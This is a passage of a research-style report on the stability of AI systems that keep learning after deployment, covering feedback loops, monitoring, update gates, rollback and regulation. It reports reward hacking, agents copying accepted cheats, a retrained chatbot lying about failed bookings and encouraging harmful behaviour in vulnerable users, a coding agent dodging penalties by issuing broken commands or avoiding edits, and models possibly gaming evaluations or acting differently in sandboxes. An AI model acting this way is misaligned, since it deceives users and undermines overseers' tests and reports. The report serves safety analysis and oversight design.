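Another test for chaos is to track the volume of a small cloud of starting points. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) notes that it is difficult in general to decide whether chaos occurs over a large region, and uses Cheung and Piliouras's observation that if the cloud's volume grows exponentially, the cloud must be stretching in at least one direction. A shrinking volume does not rule out chaos. In Sato and Crutchfield's game, the volume halves about every 17 time units even on the chaotic attractor, because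 the cloud stretches in one direction while shrinking faster in others.

Contraction, the property behind the convergence theorem for retraining, can rule out both problems. For the joint map F, it means that for some q below 1 and every two states z and w that the system can reach,

distance(F(z), F(w)) ≤ q × distance(z, w).

All runs with the same inputs then approach one another, so the system cannot be chaotic or have a second attractor. If F does not change over time, the runs also approach a single fixed point, which rules out cycles.

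The analyst may need an unusual measure of distance. In the first section's example with c = −2 and η = 0.1, a gap of 1 in θ alone becomes a gap of 1 in x and 0.9 in θ after one step, so the ordinary distance grows by about a third. But the quantity

0.2x² − 0.4xθ + θ²,

applied to the gaps in x and θ, shrinks to exactly 65 per cent of its value at every step. Using its square root as the distance proves that the system is a contraction with q of about 0.81. For a large neural network, nobody may know which distance to try.

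For the predictors above, measuring distance in ln(p/(1 − p)) shows that all runs converge if s is below 8, or if W is below 7 at η = 0.05. The models still settle when W is between 7 and about 8.5, but this test can't prove it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers build contractive update rules, so that a system's long-run behaviour is easier to predict. Making the learner's rule contractive is not enough to ensure convergence. In the first section, the learner and the environment were each contractive, but the combined system still diverged. Contraction is also a drawback in a system that is supposed to remember, because it makes the system forget. If each interaction shrinks differences by 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent of what a user taught the system is left after about 460 further interactions.

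Bricman also proposes looking for structural stability, meaning that small changes to the system itself, such as its learning rate or training data, leave its general behaviour the same. The predictors are not structurally stable near a total influence of 8.5, where a slight increase makes them cycle instead of settling. For AI training, Bricman would run a training process from many starting points, for instance by resampling the examples that people supply, and measure how widely the results vary.

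The proposal doesn't define how to measure that spread. One could compare two models by their outputs on a shared set of inputs, but they may disagree sharply on an input nobody tried. Bricman suggests searching for the inputs on which they disagree most, and perhaps proving a limit on the disagreement, but describes these as very rough thoughts. There is even less guidance on comparing two training processes. A narrow spread could also be a bad sign, because a process that always leads to the same values may keep them locked in after people have changed their minds.

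## Applying the analysis to AI systems that learn after release

An AI system can change after release even if its weights stay fixed, because it can learn from the text in its context and from notes it has stored. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning (learning after deployment) into three levels by what changes.

### Three levels of continual learning

| What changes | State of the learner | Update rule | How outputs return as inputs |
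|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | The text of the current session | Append each message, reply and tool result | The user or a tool responds, and the model rereads its own replies |
| Stored memory | Notes, files or database entries that outlast the session | Write, edit, retrieve or delete entries | Later sessions or other agents read what the system wrote |
| Weights | The parameters of the neural network | Run a training step on recent interactions | Users react to the model, and their reactions become training data |

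Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system with an internal state z, which it updates after each turn using the input, its own output and any feedback. Its next output depends on both z and the new input. They do not model the environment's dynamics in detail, so z covers only the learner. A joint analysis also needs the environment's state x. For a coding agent, x includes the code the agent has already changed, and for a chatbot, x includes what the user has come to believe.

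Changes at one level can cause changes at another. A conversation may leave a note in memory, the note enters the context of later conversations, and the conversations it influences may become training data. Clearing the context then removes only part of what the system has learned.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases, because the system does not adapt by itself. This distinction matters less for a joint analysis, because there is a loop whenever the users of one version supply the data for the next. The lending example has such a loop, even though the bank releases each new model deliberately. But if people can change the training method between versions, the update rule is no longer fixed, and a proof about the old rule may not apply to the new one.

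### What deployed systems do

Widely used AI systems already learn from context and from stored memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the memory features of chatbots such as ChatGPT as examples, along with coding agents that edit their own files. The weights of these products usually stay fixed between releases.

The code editor Cursor is an exception because it keeps training its Tab model after release. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor deploys a version, records which suggestions people accept, and updates the weights by reinforcement learning. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion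 earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model earns more by showing nothing when p is below 25 per cent.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same number of requests, users would therefore accept about as many suggestions as before and reject fewer.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and deploys it, as often as every five hours. In a trial comparing versions on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

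Such a loop can settle or diverge much faster than the bank's. At five hours per round, Cursor would complete 44 rounds of retraining in about nine days, while a lender that retrains quarterly would need eleven years. But programmers do not change their habits in five hours. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the reward would not reflect a slow change such as people reviewing its code less carefully. The model could therefore seem to have settled long before its users finish responding to it.

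Other companies retrain more slowly. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's edit suggestions and tests them offline, then with its own engineers, then on a small share of real requests. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year.

Several methods that change weights during use are still at the research stage. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), TTT-LM and TTT-E2E update parts of a model while it reads a long text, so that the weights partly replace the context. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that updates an agent's weights from single attempts at real tasks, behind an ordinary chat interface. Cursor, by contrast, trains one model on data from many users. When it described Composer, it was still exploring versions for particular organisations.

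### Feedback with fixed weights

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. It can happen without any training, when only the model's context changes. *COBALT* (2026) calls this in-context reward hacking, a term it traces to work by Pan and colleagues (2024) and others. The model keeps revising its output in response to faulty feedback and drifts away from the behaviour it learned in training. *COBALT* reports a considerable number of such cases in recent models that were given incorrect test results for their code.

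An early hack may also make later ones more likely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a word game in a file that the model could find. Three models each played 20 series of ten games, with all earlier games still in context. The models often needed several games to find the file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

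There are simpler explanations for the hacking that Roth and colleagues call "addictive". After the first hack, the model's context shows where the answer is. The series that contain a first hack may also be the ones in which the model was more likely to hack from the start. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to control whether the model's context includes the first hack.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and instructed it not to write code just to pass that test. Vaid kept the agents' weights fixed and varied their context, mainly through a shared record of teammates' submissions that agents could read before submitting their own.

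Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. The figure was 94 per cent when the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. When an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Safety testing one agent at a time would miss most of this behaviour, much as testing a frozen system misses instability that comes from the return path.

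Vaid's figures give a rough idea of how a group would behave over time. With gpt-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 9 per cent of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheats, 86 per cent when it held one and 94 per cent when it held three. Suppose four such agents read the previous round's record, decide independently, and have every cheat accepted. A record with no cheats has a 31 per cent chance of gaining at least one in each round, so it lasts about three rounds on average. After a round with one cheat, the chance that none of the four cheats in the next is about 1 in 2,600. The group therefore has something close to two attractors, one honest and one cheating, and it leaves the honest one far more easily.

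Cheating also spread through networks in which each of 256 agents saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In networks that started with one planted cheater, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, growing by about 40 per cent each round. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 per cent after three rounds.

The effect persisted mostly through the conversation context and only a little through stored notes. On a new problem within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

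The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results do not show how often such cascades start in ordinary use.

### Feedback through changed weights

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current model held conversations, another language model rated its replies as a user might, and training changed Llama's weights to make highly rated replies more likely.

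Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, a chatbot gave therapy-style advice, and only 2 per cent of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. It learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest.

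Average scores can hide such behaviour. Even if the model harmed every vulnerable user, only 2 per cent of conversations would be harmful, and a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of those users. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

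The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even as 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings stopped improving, so the process had settled by that measure. All the users were simulated, but the result with 2 per cent vulnerable users makes the findings less dependent on how typical those users are.

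A related failure reached users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Most automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update.

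OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. The model's weights had changed through retraining. Stored memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode shows that user ratings can make a deployed model more sycophantic, but OpenAI withdrew the model too soon to show whether its behaviour would have stabilised or kept getting worse with further rounds of retraining.

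Cursor's loop ran for many rounds and produced two reward hacks. In one, Composer learned to issue broken tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but Jackson and colleagues explain that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, however rarely the model edited. The editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. This is evidence that the deployed loop had no acceptable fixed point under its original update rule.

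### What carries over from slow learning

Averaging works only if the learner changes slowly compared with its environment. A developer can keep weight updates small by lowering the learning rate, but there is no equivalent setting for learning from context. In Vaid's experiment, one accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in a single step.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, keeps recent facts and preferences in a fast memory and changes weights less often, with regression tests around each change. This separates fast variables from slow ones, as the two-time-scale theorems require. The theorems also require the memory to settle while the weights stay fixed, which may not happen if new entries are based on earlier ones.

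The analysis requires the users' response time, which is not known. A developer could estimate it by keeping one version in service and measuring how long users' behaviour keeps changing. If it keeps changing for three months, weekly weight updates are fast compared with the users' response, however small each update is.

### What carries over from Lyapunov proofs

Developers cannot give a joint Lyapunov proof for a chatbot because they have no suitable error to measure, not because the network is too large. Akbari and colleagues derived an update rule for a transformer that controlled a real quadrotor, but they could measure the quadrotor's distance from its planned path and knew how its controls affected its motion. A chatbot has no planned path. A developer can measure users' approval, but the simulated users' approval rose while the booking assistant learned to lie to them, so a proof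 that approval rises would not show that a chatbot is honest.

The state is also only partly measurable, because a developer can copy every weight and stored note but cannot read the user's beliefs. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose instead tracking a behavioural profile, a summary of what the system can do and tends to do, estimated from tests. A profile is much easier to track, but it is not a state in the technical sense, because two assistants with the same profile may have different stored notes and respond differently to the same next message.

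A Lyapunov proof could still cover a small part of a system, such as a rule that adjusts how often an agent asks for human help. The designer would need to measure that rule's error and put a limit on how much the rest of the system disturbs it.

### What carries over from barriers

Barriers transfer well when the limit is on actions that ordinary software can block. Suppose an agent has a spending budget, and let h be the money left. If a shield blocks every payment larger than h, h never falls below zero, whatever the agent learns. This holds without any model of the agent, provided every payment goes through the shield and the agent cannot alter the shield.

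No comparable formula exists for manipulation or bad advice. A developer can train a classifier to score replies, but learning changes the replies, so the classifier's measured error rate may stop being accurate. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise say that shielding requires a formalism that does not transfer cleanly to general-purpose models. The analysis still needs a safe set that someone can define and a bound on model error that remains valid as the system learns.

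The same problem affects statistical guarantees in robotics. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot requests help from an expert when its risk score crosses a threshold, which the designers calibrate to limit the rate of failed tasks. The robot stores the expert's corrections in its memory. The old threshold no longer guarantees that limit once the memory changes, so the method recalibrates the threshold after every update.

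*In-Cell Learning* (2026) proves invariance for the weights themselves. Test reports and approvals refer to one exact released file, so an ordinary weight update invalidates them. To avoid this, the paper's training method cannot move the weights outside a set whose members are all compatible with the released file. However, the proof does not limit the model's behaviour. A model that has learned anything must behave differently on some inputs, and those could be the ones that matter for safety.

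### What carries over from retraining theorems

Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition of the original convergence theorem. Versions of the theorem that suit them better still need a bound on how strongly users respond, which would have to come from deployment experiments. The regret theorem does not need that bound, but it requires a proven limit on regret, which deep networks lack.

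Cursor's training method for Tab also differs from refitting, so a proof for refitting does not cover it. The method accounts for how a suggestion affects the chance of reward, a part of the model's influence that refitting ignores. But it treats the mix of coding situations as given, so it leaves out slower changes in how people program.

Hardt's ratio of successive changes is still useful as a warning. Suppose three successive versions edit code in 60, 57 and 53 per cent of conversations. The changes are −3 and −4 points, so the ratio is 1.33 and the decline is accelerating. With about 100,000 conversations per version, this would stand out from sampling noise. At five hours per version, Cursor could make the comparison within a day. The ratio describes only the behaviour the developer chose to measure, and outside changes can distort it.

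### Whether deployment can change a system's goals

These feedback effects concern particular behaviours, but the 2026 forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning after release could also change a system's goals in three ways. First, deployment acts as further training on data the developer has not selected. For example, a model that learns to do well at a sales job might become more manipulative, as people in such jobs sometimes do.

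Reflection may also change an agent's values. An agent whose goals conflict may decide which matters most, or reinterpret them all as examples of one simpler value. A continual learner can keep such conclusions after a session ends, whereas a system without memory loses them. Copies of a model that share memories or weight updates could also pass values to one another. Citing Alex Mallen, the post argues that values that favour gaining influence would spread most readily, because they give a system a reason to spread them.

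The post also argues that continual learning ends the "last-mover advantage" of safety measures. At present, developers can finish safety training and test the model before release, and nothing later changes the weights. If the model keeps learning, its experience in deployment will change the weights after those steps. The post adds that filtering dangerous material out of the training data would become less useful, because the model could learn the material after release. Chan similarly argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that evaluation results cannot be assumed to hold for a model that keeps changing.

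Later training can outweigh earlier safety training, as a small calculation shows. Suppose safety training sets some tendency to 1, deployment rewards 0, and each update closes 0.1 per cent of the remaining gap to 0. With one update every five hours, only about 17 per cent of the tendency remains after a year. If each cycle also includes safety training that closes 0.3 per cent of the gap back to 1, the tendency settles near 0.75. The post suggests repeated training of this kind, but the results of Williams and colleagues make the calculation look optimistic. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, their model learned to harm the few users who rewarded it.

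According to the post, the risks are greatest when updates are opaque and can carry the system arbitrarily far from the version that the developer tested. Limiting that distance is a sensible precaution, similar to projection in adaptive control, which keeps parameters within a fixed range. But staying close to the tested version does not guarantee safe behaviour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares reward hacking through weights, selection among outputs and stored prompts, and shows that distance alone cannot rank how vulnerable they are, because the location of the flaw in the scoring also matters.

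One objection is that developers may not need to change weights after release. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, since updating weights during use tends to cause forgetting or allows only very small changes. People could then read what a system has learned and delete it, which would make correction easier. But agents can still learn to cheat from plain text, as most of Vaid's agents did when they copied the accepted cheat.

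The evidence for goal change is also much weaker than the evidence for feedback. Vaid's agents copied a way to pass one test, and the effect mostly disappeared when only notes carried over, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that values spread through memory. To argue that reflection could change goals, the post relies on analogies with human philosophers. It concedes that an agent which questions its subgoals may not question its highest goals, and it expects companies to be reluctant to release systems with unlimited, opaque updates. Continual learning could even improve safety if monitors can read stored memories and developers can correct faults soon after they appear.

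Freezing the system also has risks. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, and that fixed policies are not a viable safer alternative because they either degrade or need human intervention as the world changes. An adaptive controller with a frozen gain fails in the same way when its plant changes. This is a good argument for updating a deployed system, but not for letting it update itself, since a developer can also respond to change by testing and releasing a new version.

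## Approving, monitoring and stopping updates

An operator without a stability proof must still decide whether a released system may learn and under what controls. Freezing the learner is the simplest control, but researchers disagree about whether it makes a system safer.

### Freezing the learner or letting it learn

Fazl Barez argues in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a safety evaluation holds only while the model in use is the same as the model tested. He imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it learns to refuse less often.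 After six months, the model in use is no longer the one described in the test report.

The assistant is hypothetical, but the chatbot that Williams and colleagues retrained did learn harmful behaviour that standard tests missed.

*Position* makes the opposing case by pointing out that a frozen policy's environment changes, both because of the policy's own actions and because of outside events. Its owners may also revise their goals, and situations arise that training didn't cover. One example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, where assigning a driver to one rider moves the driver and so changes the options for the next rider. In 2021 Lyft deployed a matching algorithm that keeps learning from outcomes. It improved pickup times and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. These results show that continued learning can improve performance, but they are not evidence about safety.

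Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, give a clearer case of a frozen model failing. For a US Navy prototype, they trained an image classifier on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It classified every test digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent at 90 to 120 degrees. Its earlier score was no longer a guide to its accuracy, even though the classifier had not changed.

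These arguments are compatible, because an evaluation tests the joint system at one pair (x, θ). The result can go out of date when learning changes θ or the world changes x. Barez therefore goes too far in treating an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update. *Position* also overstates its case in rejecting fixed policies as a safer alternative. It itself advises operators to keep a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, and a fallback is most useful if it has not changed since someone tested it.

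*Position* suggests deciding whether a system needs to keep learning by asking whether it receives continuing feedback, whether its performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is too slow, costly or inadequate. If a developer can retrain and test in time, freezing the system between releases seems safer, because people then use the model the developer tested. Otherwise, the operator needs controls on the learning itself.

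### Recording the learning state

The operator should start by recording the learner's full state, including its memory and optimiser, together with the update rule, the system's permissions and the data behind each update. Barez proposes mandatory logs of what a model learns while in use. Such logs would help an investigator work out whether harm came from the original training or from later learning.

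An attempt to undo an update can fail if the saved record is incomplete. Many optimisers use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Suppose 90 per cent carries over, and the operator restores the old weights but not the old momentum. Even if the gradients on new data are zero, the weights will move a total of nine times the length of the last step (0.9 + 0.81 + …) in the direction the operator wanted to abandon.

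Even a complete record of the learner leaves out the environment and may not be enough to repair the learner. Barez points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

### Limiting the size and rate of updates

Limits on updates give the operator time to notice a problem. They have to cover the total distance from the tested version as well as the size of each step. A hundred steps of one unit move the parameters about 10 units if the directions are random, but 100 units if steady feedback makes every step go the same way. Barez suggests "drift bounds", which trigger a new evaluation when the system moves too far from the evaluated state.

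A limit on weight changes catches large jumps, but a small change in weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. Slower updates also can't stabilise a loop whose gain is above 1, as the first section showed. Nor does the limit restrict learning from context.

Limiting updates too strictly can cause failure. The prototype by Goodman and colleagues replaced old training data with new data at an adjustable rate. When the images changed slowly, fast replacement kept the classifier accurate well outside its original range, but with slow replacement the monitor reported that the system no longer met its requirements. When the images changed quickly, neither rate helped much. Goodman and colleagues averaged only three runs for each setting, but the result fits Anderson's point that a system has to learn faster than its environment changes. In some systems, any rate slow enough for safe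 feedback may be too slow to keep up with changes in the environment.

### Testing an update before it takes effect

An update gate keeps new weights out of use until they pass tests. In the Navy prototype, each classifier has one set of weights that learns from incoming data and another held in reserve. The learning set must meet the safety and performance standards before it can replace the reserved set. The reserved set must also be failing those standards or, if the operator has chosen to maximise performance, performing worse than the learning set. The operator can also require human approval. The system uses a test dataset to check whether it has forgotten earlier tasks.

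Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish releasing validated weights from activating them on a particular robot. Keeping these steps separate would let an operator try an update on a few robots before activating it on the rest.

An approval test that compares each version only with the previous one can allow a slow decline. If the test allows each update to lose half a percentage point of accuracy, 20 updates can lose 10 points in total without any of them failing. Comparing each version with the original as well prevents this.

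Tests also miss changes in behaviour that they were not designed to measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it more likely to refer to goblins, which a test of the intended personality would not have measured.

When updates are frequent, even a good gate can let harmful ones through. A system that updates every five hours makes about 1,750 updates a year. If 1 per cent are harmful and the gate blocks 95 per cent of those, about one harmful update gets through each year. Barez also warns that a model which learns from its interactions may learn from the evaluations, and so become better at passing them without becoming safer.

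No test on stored data can show how people will respond to an update. Before its global rollout, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies and compare the results. Alternating suits a shared environment, because two algorithms running side by side would compete for the same drivers. But a switchback can miss slow responses. If drivers take months to change their working hours, they will adapt to the mixture of policies, and the comparison will not show how they would respond to either one alone.

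### Monitoring feedback and drift

Once updates are in use, the operator can estimate the strength of feedback by using Hardt's ratio to compare successive changes. To separate feedback from outside changes, the operator can keep a frozen version in service for a small, randomly chosen group of users. In the earlier example, a coding agent's editing rates of 60, 57 and 53 per cent gave a ratio of 1.33. Suppose the frozen version's rates over the same period were 60, 59 and 57 per cent. The gap between the versions then grew by 2 points each time, from 0 to 2 to 4, so the ratio for the gap is 1. Learning is still lowering the editing rate, but the acceleration came from outside changes. This comparison misses any influence that spreads from one group of users to the other.

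The operator also has to look for drift while performance is good. The drifting regulator, for example, performed best shortly before it failed. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) studies how fast a learner's data can change before its past performance stops predicting its performance at the next step.

Zaichyk measures change by the Fisher–Rao distance, which is larger when two distributions are easier to tell apart. For a bell curve of fixed width, moving the mean by one standard deviation counts as a distance of 1. The drift budget over T steps is

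C = Σ (d(t) + ακ(t)).

Here d(t) is the change that would have happened anyway, κ(t) is approximately the extra change that the learner's actions cause, and α is a weight. Now compare the average loss that the learner recorded with the average loss it would have had if each model had faced the next step's data. Apart from a remainder that is small when the learner's actions are small, the expected gap between these averages is at most

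a/√T + b·C/T,

where a depends on how noisy the loss is and b on how strongly the loss responds to drift.

More data reduce the first term but not the second, which depends on the average speed of drift. With a = b = 1 and an average drift of 0.05 per step, the two terms are equal after 400 steps. The bound never falls below 0.05, however long the operator collects data. Zaichyk proves that, for some processes, no estimation method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

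In a simulation, a neural network learned from a teacher whose rule shifted partly in response to the network. A formula with these terms explained about 78 per cent of the variation in the gap. Per unit, drift that the learner caused widened the gap almost four times as much as outside drift. This supports tracking the two kinds separately, although the ratio will differ in other systems.

Monitoring losses alone can miss a problem. Zaichyk gives the example of a target that alternates between A and −A. A learner that always predicts the previous value has a constant squared error of 4A², but always predicting zero would reduce the error to A².

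An operator usually sees only part of the data, which makes drift look slower than it is. In another simulation by Zaichyk, three increasingly coarse monitors registered about 76, 55 and 33 per cent of the true drift rate. Fast drift on a monitor is therefore a good reason to investigate, but slow drift may only mean that the monitor is measuring the wrong thing. Slow drift can also add up. A bell curve that moves 0.01 standard deviations per step in one direction will have moved 100 standard deviations after 10,000 steps, so the operator also has to track how far the system has moved from the tested conditions.

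Barez also proposes monitoring the model's internals. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might spot a problem before the model's behaviour changed. Barez acknowledges that mature tools for this do not exist. Even with such tools, a model might learn to bypass the features while they remained intact.

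### Returning to an earlier version

The operator should keep a tested earlier version ready and decide in advance what will trigger a return to it. The trigger has to allow for delay. If a harmful tendency grows by a fifth each round, and the operator needs four rounds to detect it and respond, the tendency will roughly double in that time, so the operator has to set the trigger at less than half the level it can tolerate.

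Restoring the learner does not restore the environment. In *Position*'s formal model, the environment's response depends on the whole history of interaction, and no agent can return to an earlier point. For San Francisco parking, Ray and colleagues estimate that 95.9 per cent of the old pattern carries over each week. At that rate, half the effect of a price change would remain about 17 weeks after the city reversed it. If the environment has several attractors, it may never return to its earlier state.

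The earlier version may also no longer suit the environment, since developers tested it under the old conditions. Notes that the withdrawn version wrote will keep influencing the restored one unless the operator removes them. If learning resumes under the same update rule, the failure can recur. For example, restoring an earlier Composer would not have stopped it from learning to avoid edits again, because avoiding them still earned more reward. Restoring an earlier version mainly gives developers time to find the cause, and a shield can block the most dangerous actions meanwhile.

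### Evaluating whole trajectories

Testing every update is impractical when a system learns separately for each user, since a million users could produce a million different versions in a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating trajectories instead, the paths a system's behaviour can take as it learns. Evaluators would map the range of behaviour a system could develop before releasing it, then forecast how each deployed copy's behaviour will change.

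The mapping would take place in a sandbox, where many copies of the system go through long simulated deployments. Evaluators could script the inputs, including attacks, or simulate users who react to what the system does. They could also let the system choose its own next input, for instance by deciding which tool to use. At regular intervals, the sandbox would pause learning and test what the system can do and tends to do.

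These runs would also supply training data for a forecasting monitor. Each example would link the behaviour that evaluators measured to the system's earlier state and the interactions in between. After release, the monitor would estimate the chance that a copy is moving toward harmful behaviour, and signal when its forecasts are becoming unreliable. As an early example, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Bigelow and colleagues (2025), who used a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context.

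Simulations that reveal no problems provide only limited reassurance about a system that will be widely deployed. A problem that affects 1 per cent of deployments has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 300 simulated runs, but would cause 10,000 bad outcomes among a million users. The system might also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a sandbox.

The simulated users are probably the weakest part of the proposal. If they respond less strongly than real users, the sandbox will have a lower loop gain than the deployment. A system could then settle in every simulation and still diverge in use.

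Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest four ways to design systems whose paths are easier to predict:

- **Contractive update rules** make differences between copies shrink over time.
- **Intrinsic objectives** shape what the system seeks out. Rewarding curiosity takes it into more of its possible states but makes it more sensitive to small differences. Rewarding it for avoiding surprise steadies it but may trap it in a bad state.
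- **Gated adaptation** stops the system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable.
- **Circuit breakers** pause or reverse learning when forecasts fail or the system approaches behaviour that nobody has mapped.

They present these as promising directions but have not yet tested them. Gates and circuit breakers seem the easiest to add to existing products because they do not require a new learning method. All four are voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market pressure to lead only some developers to adopt them.

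### Rules for systems that keep learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to get changes authorised in advance. Its current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A manufacturer's plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it do not need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new application.

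These plans are optional and the guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in a law Congress passed in December 2022. The previous version of the guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), explicitly includes devices that update themselves automatically. According to the same document, the law lets the FDA set performance requirements for changes and require notification if a device does not work as intended under the plan.

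In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that clear boundaries on automatic updates would help the agency's review. They gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its update plan allows retraining for speed if sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version that is 20 per cent faster and equally accurate can go straight into use, but a version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application.

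The impact assessment compares each changed version with the original device, which guards against the slow decline that a gate can miss. It also considers the combined effect of all the changes. But the FDA describes the assessment as covering the device and the parts that work with it, and does not call for a model of how doctors' responses change the next round of training data. The hypothetical cancer centre's self-fulfilling model could therefore meet every accuracy target while harming patients.

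Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must design them to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops. Article 43 treats pre-planned changes much as the FDA does. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

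These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A coding assistant would not usually count as high-risk, so the feedback provision would not cover a loop like Cursor's.

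Article 15 comes closest to treating the learner and its environment as one system, because it covers the path from outputs back to inputs. It does not require a provider to estimate the strength of that feedback or to show where repeated updates will settle. It also refers to biased outputs, which makes it unclear whether it covers the lending example. The bank's self-fulfilling predictions would match its records, so the bank could argue that they were never biased.
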